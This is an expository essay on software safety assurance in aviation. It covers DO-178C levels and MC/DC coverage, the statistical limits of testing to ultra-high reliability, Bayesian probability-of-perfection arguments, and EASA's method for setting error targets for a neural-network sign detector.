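Development assurance is a disciplined process meant to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and code. Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA says that this may still work for simple systems. Manufacturers use development assurance for complex systems, which have too many internal states to test exhaustively.

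### What the levels require

DO-178C has five levels, which normally follow from the most severe failure condition to which the software could contribute.

| Level | Severity | Number of objectives | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |
| D | Minor | 26 | Plans, control of versions, high-level requirements and tests against them |
| C | Major | 62 | Detailed requirements, review of the code against them, tests that execute every statement |
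| B | Hazardous | 69 | Tests that take every decision in the code both ways, more checking by people who didn't do the work |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Tests that show each condition within a decision affecting the outcome on its own, checks on code that the compiler adds, still more independent checking |

The largest step is from level D to level C, the lowest level at which reviewers must examine the code itself. From C upwards, developers must also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code their tests exercise. They write the tests from the requirements, so if no test reaches a piece of code, the code may be unnecessary or a requirement may be missing.

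Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose that the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft stop after landing, should rise only if sensors on both main landing gear legs detect weight, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". A test with weight on both legs makes the spoilers rise and executes every statement. Adding a test with weight on neither leg covers both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B. The faulty program passes both tests. MC/DC also requires tests with weight on only one leg, and these expose the mistake.

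### Whether rigour is evidence of reliability

None of these objectives measures how often the finished program fails, so anyone who concludes that level A software is reliable enough for a catastrophic failure condition has to infer the software's quality from that of its development process.

The service record is the most persuasive evidence for that inference. In 2022, when about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reported nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178C and its predecessor. In that time, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements. The theoretical argument for the inference is that a program with no faults never fails, and that careful development makes the absence of faults more likely. Rigour could therefore support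 strong confidence in a program even if nobody could measure its failure rate. Some researchers have formalised this idea as a probability of perfection.

The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that better processes can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to be evidence that a particular system is dependable. A factory can judge its process from a sample of its products because they are all alike, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. Even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

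Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, adds that hardly anyone collects the data that could settle the question. The software industry has nothing comparable to the US records of every fatal road accident, which let researchers relate risk to a car's design. He singles out MC/DC as extremely costly and says studies have yet to substantiate its benefit. His article builds on the council's study, so the two are not independent.

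The service record doesn't fully answer this criticism. It covers software at every level, installed in aircraft with backups and trained crews, so a program can fail without destroying the aircraft. It also can't show that level A software fails less often than level B software, because there are no losses of this kind at either level to compare. And the paper that relies on this record argues that a good service history is a poor guide to how an individual program will perform in future. The paper's position is still defensible, because a record covering many programs is better evidence about a process than the history of one program is. The record is therefore decent evidence that aviation's whole approach works, but it is no basis for estimating a failure rate for level A software.

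The same paper describes a rare attempt at measurement, a 2018 trial in which researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six real automotive functions. Three people then looked for them independently: one by human review, one with help from a commercial tool and one with a tool based on formal methods, which check a design mathematically. All three found all 48 errors, but only the formal tool found a 49th that nobody had planted. The formal tool was also 60–80% faster. The trial was small, and one of the paper's two authors works for the company that makes the formal tool. Still, the extra error shows that a method can find every planted error and miss a real one.

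The council would instead ask for evidence about the product itself. The developer would state the system's properties and the assumptions made about its surroundings, then support those claims with tests and analysis. The process would still matter, for instance to show that the software on the aircraft is the software the engineers tested.

### When the requirements are wrong

Defenders and critics agree that rigorous development gives little protection against bad requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because its spoilers and reverse thrust came on late. The requirements allowed them only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the spoiler example above, MC/DC would have confirmed that the program waited for both legs, which was the problem at Warsaw. Jackson, who gives a simplified account in which the wheels failed to turn on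 a wet runway, argues that the designers should have written the requirement in terms of the aircraft being on the ground. They might then have checked more carefully whether the sensor signal always matched that condition.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a much worse case. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function that lowered the nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, which it measured using one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software implemented its requirements correctly, but the requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failure.

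The requirements had passed because of an error in the functional hazard assessment. In a 2019 report on Boeing's assumptions, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it with the usual controls. Its simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that triggered it. On the accident flights, the same fault also shook the control column and produced airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once. Indonesia's final report on the first crash, also from 2019, concluded that the incorrect assumptions about crews had made reliance on a single sensor appear acceptable.

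The choice of class mattered because a major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, a design in which one sensor could cause it would have been unacceptable no matter how reliable the sensor was. A fault tree could not have revealed the mistake, because the severity class is an input to the analysis.

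The National Research Council and the FAA disagree about how to treat the crew in such an analysis. The Council says that if a safety claim depends on pilots behaving in a certain way, the analysis should include the probability of human error. The FAA rejects such probabilities as infeasible and instead asks specialists to verify, with simulator or flight tests in complex situations, that the crew will notice the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. If the indications are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. The FAA understandably distrusts an invented error rate for a startled crew, but its approach lets the calculation treat an uncertain response as certain.

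The current guidance, from 2024, puts more emphasis on clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and they may not use crew action as a substitute for a sound design.

### What a learned component lacks

Both kinds of evidence depend on something that a learned component lacks. Development assurance needs requirements detailed enough for engineers to trace the code to them. For example, the pump program might be required to open the standby valve if the main pressure stays below a stated value for half a second, and a reviewer can find the lines that do this. The sign detector's network instead has numbers fitted to example images, and no reviewer can say which requirement a given number serves or whether it is correct. The MCAS requirement was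 wrong, but it was written down, so someone could have challenged it.

An assessor can learn very little about such a component from structural coverage. A typical image classifier performs almost the same sequence of calculations on every image, whether it recognises a clean sign or misses a snow-covered one, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all its code.

Fault analysis needs a list of failure modes and their rates. The modes are easy to list at the level of the function. The FAA notes that software for predicting windshear, a sudden change in the wind, may be complex, but its failures come down to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Similarly, the sign detector can miss a sign or report one that isn't there. Finding the rates is harder for a trained network. An analyst can take a microcircuit's total failure rate from similar circuits in service,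 even without knowing the failure mechanisms, but experience with one network gives no such rate for another trained on different images, or even for the same network after retraining.

Pai expects authorities to require both a development assurance level and a numerical target for learned components. For now, EASA also caps the level at which it will accept them. Learned components have no traceable requirements and no failure rate from similar parts, so the developer has to get the number from the trained network itself, and the obvious first step is to test it.

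## What tests without failure can prove

If testers taxi an aircraft with the sign detector past thousands of "No Entry" signs and the system warns of every one, the simplest estimate of its failure probability is zero. That estimate is not credible, but the testers can calculate how high the probability could be before a record with no failures would be surprising.

If the system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent of one another, the probability of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the testers find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

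$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A higher *p* would make a record with no misses even less likely, so 3/*n* is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. To support a claim of at most one missed sign in 1,000, the testers therefore need 3,000 signs without a miss at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%.

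The same formula holds for functions that run continuously, with hours in place of demands. Supporting a claim of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one unit, or 342 years on a thousand units running day and night. If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same claim takes a test more than 50% longer.

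The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above 3/*n*, fewer than one such test in twenty would end without a failure. Passing is also hard for a good system. A detector at the claimed limit has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a miss, and one with a tenth of that failure probability has a 74% chance. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a system far more reliable than it claims.

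### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the test inputs follow the operational profile, that the trials are independent, that the testers notice every failure and that the system stays the same throughout.

If the test profile is wrong, the true failure rate can exceed the bound. In the earlier example with three weather conditions, a tester who never encountered low sun on a wet surface would have an 83% chance of completing 100,000 hours without a failure. After such a run, the formula would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The airline whose home airport faces the winter sun would experience about 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, more than three times the bound.

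The number of trials in a test depends on whether the results are independent. A tester who counted the twelve near-identical images from one approach as twelve trials would overstate the evidence twelvefold. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to relax the assumption of independence. An assessor who suspects that the results are correlated can include that doubt in the calculation and still get a conservative bound.

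Testing also needs an oracle, the person or program that decides whether each response was right. If the oracle detects only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean demands support a claim of one failure in 500 instead of one in 1,000. A missed sign is easy to overlook because the system does nothing, so the testers need a separate record of where the signs were.

Correcting the software or retraining the network creates a different system, so strictly the count starts again from zero. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the conditions on versions and profiles are so strict that IEC 61508's guidance on using past operation as evidence hardly ever applies to software. Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets even the standard's lowest reliability level for critical hardware, one failure in 100,000 hours, takes nearly 500,000 failure-free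 hours. An assessor also can't allow for a slightly different profile by slightly lowering the confidence, because a small change in a program's inputs can change its behaviour completely.

Doubt about any of these assumptions lowers confidence in the claim. Bishop and colleagues point out that the size of this effect is hard to calculate and usually depends on expert judgement.

### Testing towards one in a billion

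In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that testing cannot measure the reliability of the most critical software. Their example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait on average to see one failure. A statistically satisfactory test would need several failures, so it would take longer.

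| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can test quickly. The expected test time is roughly

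$$\frac{\text{time to test one input} \times \text{inputs per mission}}{\text{allowed failure probability per mission}}$$

With ten inputs per second and a tenth of a second per test, this gives the 1.14 million years in the table. At one input a day, with each test still taking a tenth of a second, it gives 1.3 years, and at one input a month it gives 16 days. They regard these figures as optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing for each input and the testers must also check each answer. A digital flight control system receives at least ten inputs per second, so the exception for slow systems doesn't apply to it.

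Testing without failure does help with functions that act on demand, such as the sign detector. In Pai's example, an aircraft meets one sign every two hours, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ misses per hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ misses per sign. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, testers need 150,000 signs without a miss. Each recorded approach lasts about five and a half seconds, so replaying that many at normal speed would take less than ten days on one computer. But at two signs per flight, the recordings would have to come from 75,000 flights.

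### Testing and repairing

Testers normally repair faults as they find them, so failures become rarer as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures so far to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair. In principle this could save a lot of time, because testers wouldn't have to measure the final rate directly.

Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and below 0.001 after the sixth, and the logarithms of the probabilities lay close to a straight line. At ten inputs per second, the ten-hour mission requires a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but the testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. For the six programs,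 the wait for the last necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. In test data from a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. They cite an analysis of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

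Reliability growth models generally assume that each repair works, or average out the occasional repair that makes the program less reliable. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage that fault might do. To be confident that a repair hasn't done this, testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure, and for a safety-critical system that time can be impractically long.

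### An even chance of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future, using Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seems before the test, and then updates it with the results. To represent somebody with almost no prior knowledge, they treated every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the calculation gives

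$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million. To have an even chance that the system will survive another 10⁹ hours, the assessor must first observe 10⁹ hours without failure.

A prior that treats all failure rates alike is admittedly unrealistic, so the paper also considers an assessor who knows how the software was built. In its example, the assessor wants to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. To do so, the assessor must believe before the test that the chance is already about 46%. The test adds only about four percentage points, and the rest of the confidence comes from the prior.

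The choice of prior can be disputed, but a different way of representing ignorance can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Classical and Bayesian methods give answers of about the same size unless the prior is very strong.

### What testing can achieve

Many safety functions have much looser limits than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and testing can show that software meets some of them. Ashmore (2014) argues this in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, drawing on experience at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. His team's automated test environment ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, including checking each answer, so a 32-core machine would finish 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes.

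For some small programs, testers can try every possible input, which removes the need for statistics. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could run them all in a day. Sometimes testers need only try every input that should trigger a safety action. They could then measure how often the software fails to act when it should, though they would still have to consider false alarms.

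Ashmore thinks a rough estimate of software's failure rate is useful because leaving software out of a fault tree can lead engineers to focus on the wrong part. In his example, an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. If the analyst assigns the program an implausibly low rate, the third part appears to be the only problem. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the third part.

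He accepts that the method doesn't suit every program. Software that runs continuously in real time would need 4.6 million hours of testing, and testing against the requirements can't show that the requirements are right. Exhaustive testing also remains impossible for the sign detector. His argument is therefore compatible with Butler and Finelli's, which concerns stricter targets and faster systems.

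According to Bishop and colleagues, the main software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England originally had to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand, but experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this requirement. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulator accepted the revised figure based on evidence about the system's design and development. Statistical tests supported that figure at high confidence only after the reactor had been licensed.

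Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that their basic message still holds. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, and they reject the common belief that they had set a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but simulation shifts the main doubt to whether the simulated equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to reach 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

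Some people had cited the 1993 papers to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without a failure probability, arguing that the standard is right not to require 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and think that a calculation showing little ground for confidence before a system enters service is useful to the public. This seems right, but it leaves an authority with an awkward choice between refusing the system, accepting a weaker target (at least for the early years of operation), and relying on evidence that can't establish the number.

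### Adding a belief that the system has no faults

The calculations so far mostly ignore what engineers know about how a system was built. One way to include that knowledge is to estimate the probability of perfection, the chance that a program has no faults. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment and considers it possible for sufficiently simple software.

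Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use such a belief without inventing a full prior distribution. Experts rarely have enough experience to say how likely each possible failure probability is. Instead, they give only one or two figures, such as a 90% chance of perfection, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those figures.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect, and the program then handles 10,000 demands without failure. The remaining 10% covers every possible failure probability above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst prior concentrates that 10% on a single value, *q*. The calculation then has three steps:

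1. If the program is perfect, a clean record is certain. If its failure probability is *q*, a clean record has probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the expected failure probability on the next demand is

$$\frac{0.1\,q\,(1-q)^n}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^n}$$

3. The assessor chooses the *q* that makes this as large as possible. For 10,000 demands it is about 10⁻⁴, and the expected failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

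The worst value of *q* lies in the middle of the range, because a much higher *q* would almost certainly have led to a failure during the test, and with a much lower *q* the program would hardly ever fail.

A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or about 10⁻⁴, after the same test. The belief in perfection has therefore improved the result about 25 times. The improvement depends heavily on the strength of the belief:

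| Prior belief in perfection | Worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

At 10% belief in perfection, the result is slightly worse than with the uniform prior. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the uniform prior is less cautious than it looks. It implies an expected failure probability of one half before any test, but a few successes are enough to rule out most of the high values. If the assessor who is 90% sure of perfection spread the remaining 10% evenly between 0 and 1, the expected failure probability after 10,000 clean demands would be about 10⁻⁹. This is numerically close to the aviation target, but nearly all of the improvement over 4 × 10⁻⁶ comes from assuming the even spread, which nobody has justified.

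Confidence that a program is fault-free is especially useful for predictions over a long life. An assessor who is 50% sure that a program is fault-free, and has seen it run for a year without failure, can be at least 83% sure that it will survive a second year of equal use. With Littlewood and Strigini's prior for near-ignorance, the chance was 50%. The chance of no failure never falls below the assessor's initial confidence that the program is fault-free, however long the period predicted. A fault-free program also stays fault-free if some demands become more common, as long as no new kinds of demand appear, so the claim doesn't depend on the details of the operational profile.

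Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to aircraft software. They argue that 90% confidence that a program has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure meets the requirement that such a failure should not occur in the whole life of the fleet. They doubt this alone would satisfy regulators or the public, because in the other 10% of cases the program might fail on one flight in a hundred. Test results would have to rule out such high failure rates, but they wouldn't have to demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁹. The argument is reasonable for one program, but if an aircraft had a hundred such programs, about ten would be expected to contain a dangerous fault.

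### Choosing the worst case for the right question

A prior that is the worst case for one purpose can be optimistic for another. The worked example uses the *q* that maximises the expected failure probability. With that *q*, the clean test lowers the chance that the program is faulty from 10% to about 4%. The resulting 96% confidence in perfection is not conservative, because a faulty program with a smaller *q* would be harder to detect and would leave that confidence close to 90%.

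*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that using the wrong worst-case prior always makes an assessment more optimistic than is justified, so the worst case has to be derived separately for each measure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives it for the probability that software will operate without failure in the future.

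All these results still depend on the initial belief, and good evidence for it is scarce. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is better evidence of perfection than of any particular failure rate. A development team might also point to its earlier products. If all *n* of them were perfect, and the assessor started out knowing nothing about the team, the chance that the next one is also perfect is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight perfect products would then justify 90% confidence that the ninth is perfect. But nobody can be certain that the eight were perfect, or that the ninth is similar enough to them.

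In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed testing the theory experimentally, starting from the confidence in fault-freeness that standards provide. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the necessary evidence about development methods isn't widely available. For now, the method may suit companies that keep good internal records, and regulators who want to check how much of a manufacturer's claim depends on its choice of prior.

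A single failure brings the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, because a failure in a supposedly faultless product should make people withdraw it and look for the cause.

### Why learned components gain less

A neural network usually enters service with a known error rate. If the sign detector's network misclassified one test image in a hundred, its developers would know before the assessment began that it wasn't perfect. The probability of perfection would then be zero, and no later record without failures could raise it.

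Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assume in their model that a classifier's error probability can't fall below some small positive value. Like Pai, they expect some errors to remain after training on limited data, and imperfect sensors add to them. They also cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six sets of images, in which every detector made errors. Such evidence makes high confidence that a network is perfect hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that a perfect network is impossible.

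An assessor can instead start from a belief that the failure probability is below some positive bound. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes such a bound among the kinds of partial knowledge that developers could collect while building a network. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which an expert is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before any testing, the worst-case expected value is about 10⁻², because the remaining 1% of probability could fall on a system that always fails. Fifty demands without a failure reduce it to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, a large gain from a short test. Further failure-free testing can bring it closer to 5 × 10⁻⁴ but never below. Bishop and colleagues think a real expert would reach a less pessimistic conclusion, but the expert in the example has given no grounds for a lower figure.

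One proposed way round the problem is to replace perfection with near-perfection, which Strigini and Povyakalo call "quasi-fault-freeness" and Zhao develops as "quasi-perfection". The assessor claims only that the failure probability is probably below a tiny bound, rather than that it is zero. If the assessor in the worked example were 90% sure of such a bound, the result after 10,000 clean demands would be roughly the bound plus 4 × 10⁻⁶. That is still about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a bound of 10⁻⁷, but about 10⁻³ for a bound of 10⁻³.

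Quasi-perfection answers the objection that nobody can be sure a failure rate is exactly zero, but it helps little with a component whose credible error rate is one in a thousand. The evidence for a much smaller bound is supposed to come from similar products with long records without failure. That evidence is hard to get for neural networks, because a network's record no longer applies once it is retrained.

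Salako and Muhammad use an engineering target in a similar way. In their illustration, a monitor in a self-driving car decides whether to intervene, and an assessor is 90% sure before testing that it makes fewer than about 1.1 errors in ten billion decisions. If the authority wants 95% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁹ per decision, their formula requires about 840 million clean decisions, compared with 3 billion under the 3/*n* rule. The test is much shorter, but the assessor must already be highly confident that the monitor meets a target stricter than the limit. An assessor could not reasonably have that confidence in a system with a measured error rate of 1%.

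Their work also shows that one false alarm after a long clean record can destroy all confidence in the monitor, and that no later clean record restores it. This happens if the assessor has assumed only a minimum total error rate, because the worst-case prior then allows false alarms to be practically impossible in a good monitor. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify separate minimum rates for false alarms and missed hazards. The calculation also allows recovery if the records show that a failure occurred but not its type, which is dangerously optimistic because the assessor knows less than if the type had been recorded.

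Testers could also apply the prior to the whole system instead of the network. For the sign detector, they would then count clean approaches instead of clean images, and errors that the confirmation step catches would not matter. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles and allows for occasional failures. When testers can't assemble all the parts at once, the method in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) gives a conservative bound for the system from clean tests of each part.

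The whole-system approach still needs a reason to expect that the system is much more reliable than its network. The confirmation step isn't a strong reason if glare spoils all twelve images. A better candidate for perfection is a separate, very simple channel that can bring the system to a safe state when the complex channel fails. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes such a design. If tests support a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the complex channel, and the assessor puts the chance that the simple channel is imperfect at 10⁻³, together they contribute 10⁻⁶ to the system's failure probability. Adding 10⁻⁵ for causes that could defeat both channels gives a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A network could serve as the complex channel, because the claim of perfection applies only to the simple one.

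The network's own error rate can be measured in the ordinary way because the network is known to make errors. If it misclassifies about one image in a hundred, 10,000 independent test images will contain about a hundred errors, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2% without relying on any prior belief about it. The aircraft limit applies to missed warnings per flight hour, so engineers still have to work out what error rate per image it allows.

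## Turning an aircraft safety target into requirements for a learned model

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper suggests a way to connect a network's error rate with an aircraft safety target. The method uses a model's in-sample error (its average error on its training data) and its out-of-sample error (its expected error on new inputs from the ODD). The difference between them is the generalisation gap. If the sign detector's network misses the sign in 8% of its training images, and its developers can show that the gap is at most 4 percentage points, they can expect it to miss the sign in at most 12% of images in service.

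Developers can measure the in-sample error directly. They have to estimate the gap between that error and the error on images nobody has collected yet, or prove an upper limit on the gap, known as a generalisation bound.

### A nine-step route

EASA gives the following steps as an example of how an applicant could do the calculation:

1. Describe the learned model's inputs and outputs, and the ordinary software or hardware that processes the data before and after it.
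2. List the ways in which the component can fail, such as missing a sign or reporting one that isn't there.
3. Choose metrics for the model's performance, and set provisional thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability for each failure mode.
5. Bound the generalisation gap where possible, and add a margin to the metrics to allow for it.
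6. Repeat step 4 with the margins included.
7. Analyse how the later processing changes these probabilities.
8. Study the data on which the model makes unusually large errors, find the regions of the ODD where they cluster, and reduce the risk, for example by changing the architecture or restricting use.
9. Derive the safety requirements from the results.

Applicants may have to repeat the steps. If the bound in step 5 is so loose that the margins become impractical, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the rest of the system.

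The bounds hold for almost all data sets, so an unlucky sample can mislead the developers, with a small probability that they choose in advance. The bounds also apply only on average over all inputs, so a good average can still hide a dangerous part of the ODD. EASA tells applicants to take this into account but gives no formula, which leaves most of that work to step 8.

EASA also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. This is a large concession, because steps 4 and 6 consist of relating the two. EASA's announcement of the proposed Issue 03 says the scope will widen to include reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and operations with no human present. It mentions no change to the nine steps.

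### From missed signs to missed images

Pai does such a calculation for the sign detector. Failure of the warning is a minor failure condition, so the safety target is at most 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ per four-hour flight. The fault tree assigns a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to the learned component. With two signs per flight, the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this objective per taxi operation and applies it to a single encounter with a sign.

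The confirmation software needs at least six detections among the twelve images of an encounter, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images. If every image has the same probability *p* of a miss, and the misses are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

With *p* = 0.1, the network misses the sign in an average of 1.2 of the twelve images. The probability that it misses the sign in seven particular images and detects it in the other five is 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. There are 792 ways to choose the seven, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Including eight or more misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective.

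So a system can miss only one sign in 20,000 even if its network fails on one image in ten. The system gets several images of the sign in each encounter, and it misses the sign only if the network fails on most of them.

The result is very sensitive to the miss rate per image, which can be at most about 12.4% to meet the objective. At 20%, the system would miss about one sign in 260, nearly 80 times as many as at 10%.

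The number of detections required also matters. The middle column below follows from the formula. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the network reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Signs missed, at 10% misses per image | False confirmations per 12 images, at 5% false detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
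| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Lowering the requirement from six detections to five cuts missed signs by a factor of about 15 but raises false confirmations by about as much. Unlike misses, which can happen only at signs, false confirmations can happen at any time during taxiing. The fault tree has a single entry for both kinds of error, yet the example allocates the whole 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and says that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

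The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of threshold. Pai adapted a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, which used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial. It allowed a miss rate of 19% per image and required five detections. The binomial formula gives the share of signs missed with those values as 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective.

Pai then writes ten requirements covering the component, its confirmation software and the network. The network's true miss rate must not exceed 12.4%, and its measured miss rate on test data must not exceed 10%. In machine learning terms, the measured limit is a recall of at least 90%, where recall is the share of sign images in which the model finds the sign. The gap between the two limits is the margin in step 5 of EASA's route.

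One of the ten requirements sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7% of the images in an encounter, which is the mean plus one standard deviation. With twelve images, a detector exceeds this ratio if it misses three or more. But the binomial formula predicts that a detector with a 10% miss rate, which comfortably meets the objective, would miss three or more in about 11% of encounters. The figure might still be useful as a trigger for closer review.

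### When misses cluster

The calculation assumes that a miss on one image doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. Pai accepts that this is false, because images from the same approach are correlated.

The effect can be enormous. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% of encounters are hard because of low sun on a wet surface:

| Encounters | Share | Misses per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
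| Ordinary | 99% | 9.2% | 0.003% |
| Hard | 1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| All | 100% | 10% | about 1% |

The average miss rate per image is still 10%, so the network meets its requirement. But the system misses about one sign in a hundred, roughly fifty times the objective. At two signs per four-hour flight, that comes to 5 × 10⁻³ missed warnings per hour, five times the limit for the whole failure condition.

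Pai's main defence is that he assumes independence only to write the requirements, and that nobody may assume it to show that a detector meets them. Verification must use correlated images and cover all ten requirements, including the limit on missed signs. This answers the example, because the detector in the table would fail that limit.

Pai also argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction". Random misses lie between the best possible network, which detects every sign, and the worst, which misses every one, so he treats them as the worst case that the system can tolerate. This argument is weaker, because the network in the table also lies between the extremes and does far worse than random misses at the same average rate. It meets the requirement on images but not the one on signs, so meeting the first doesn't guarantee meeting the second.

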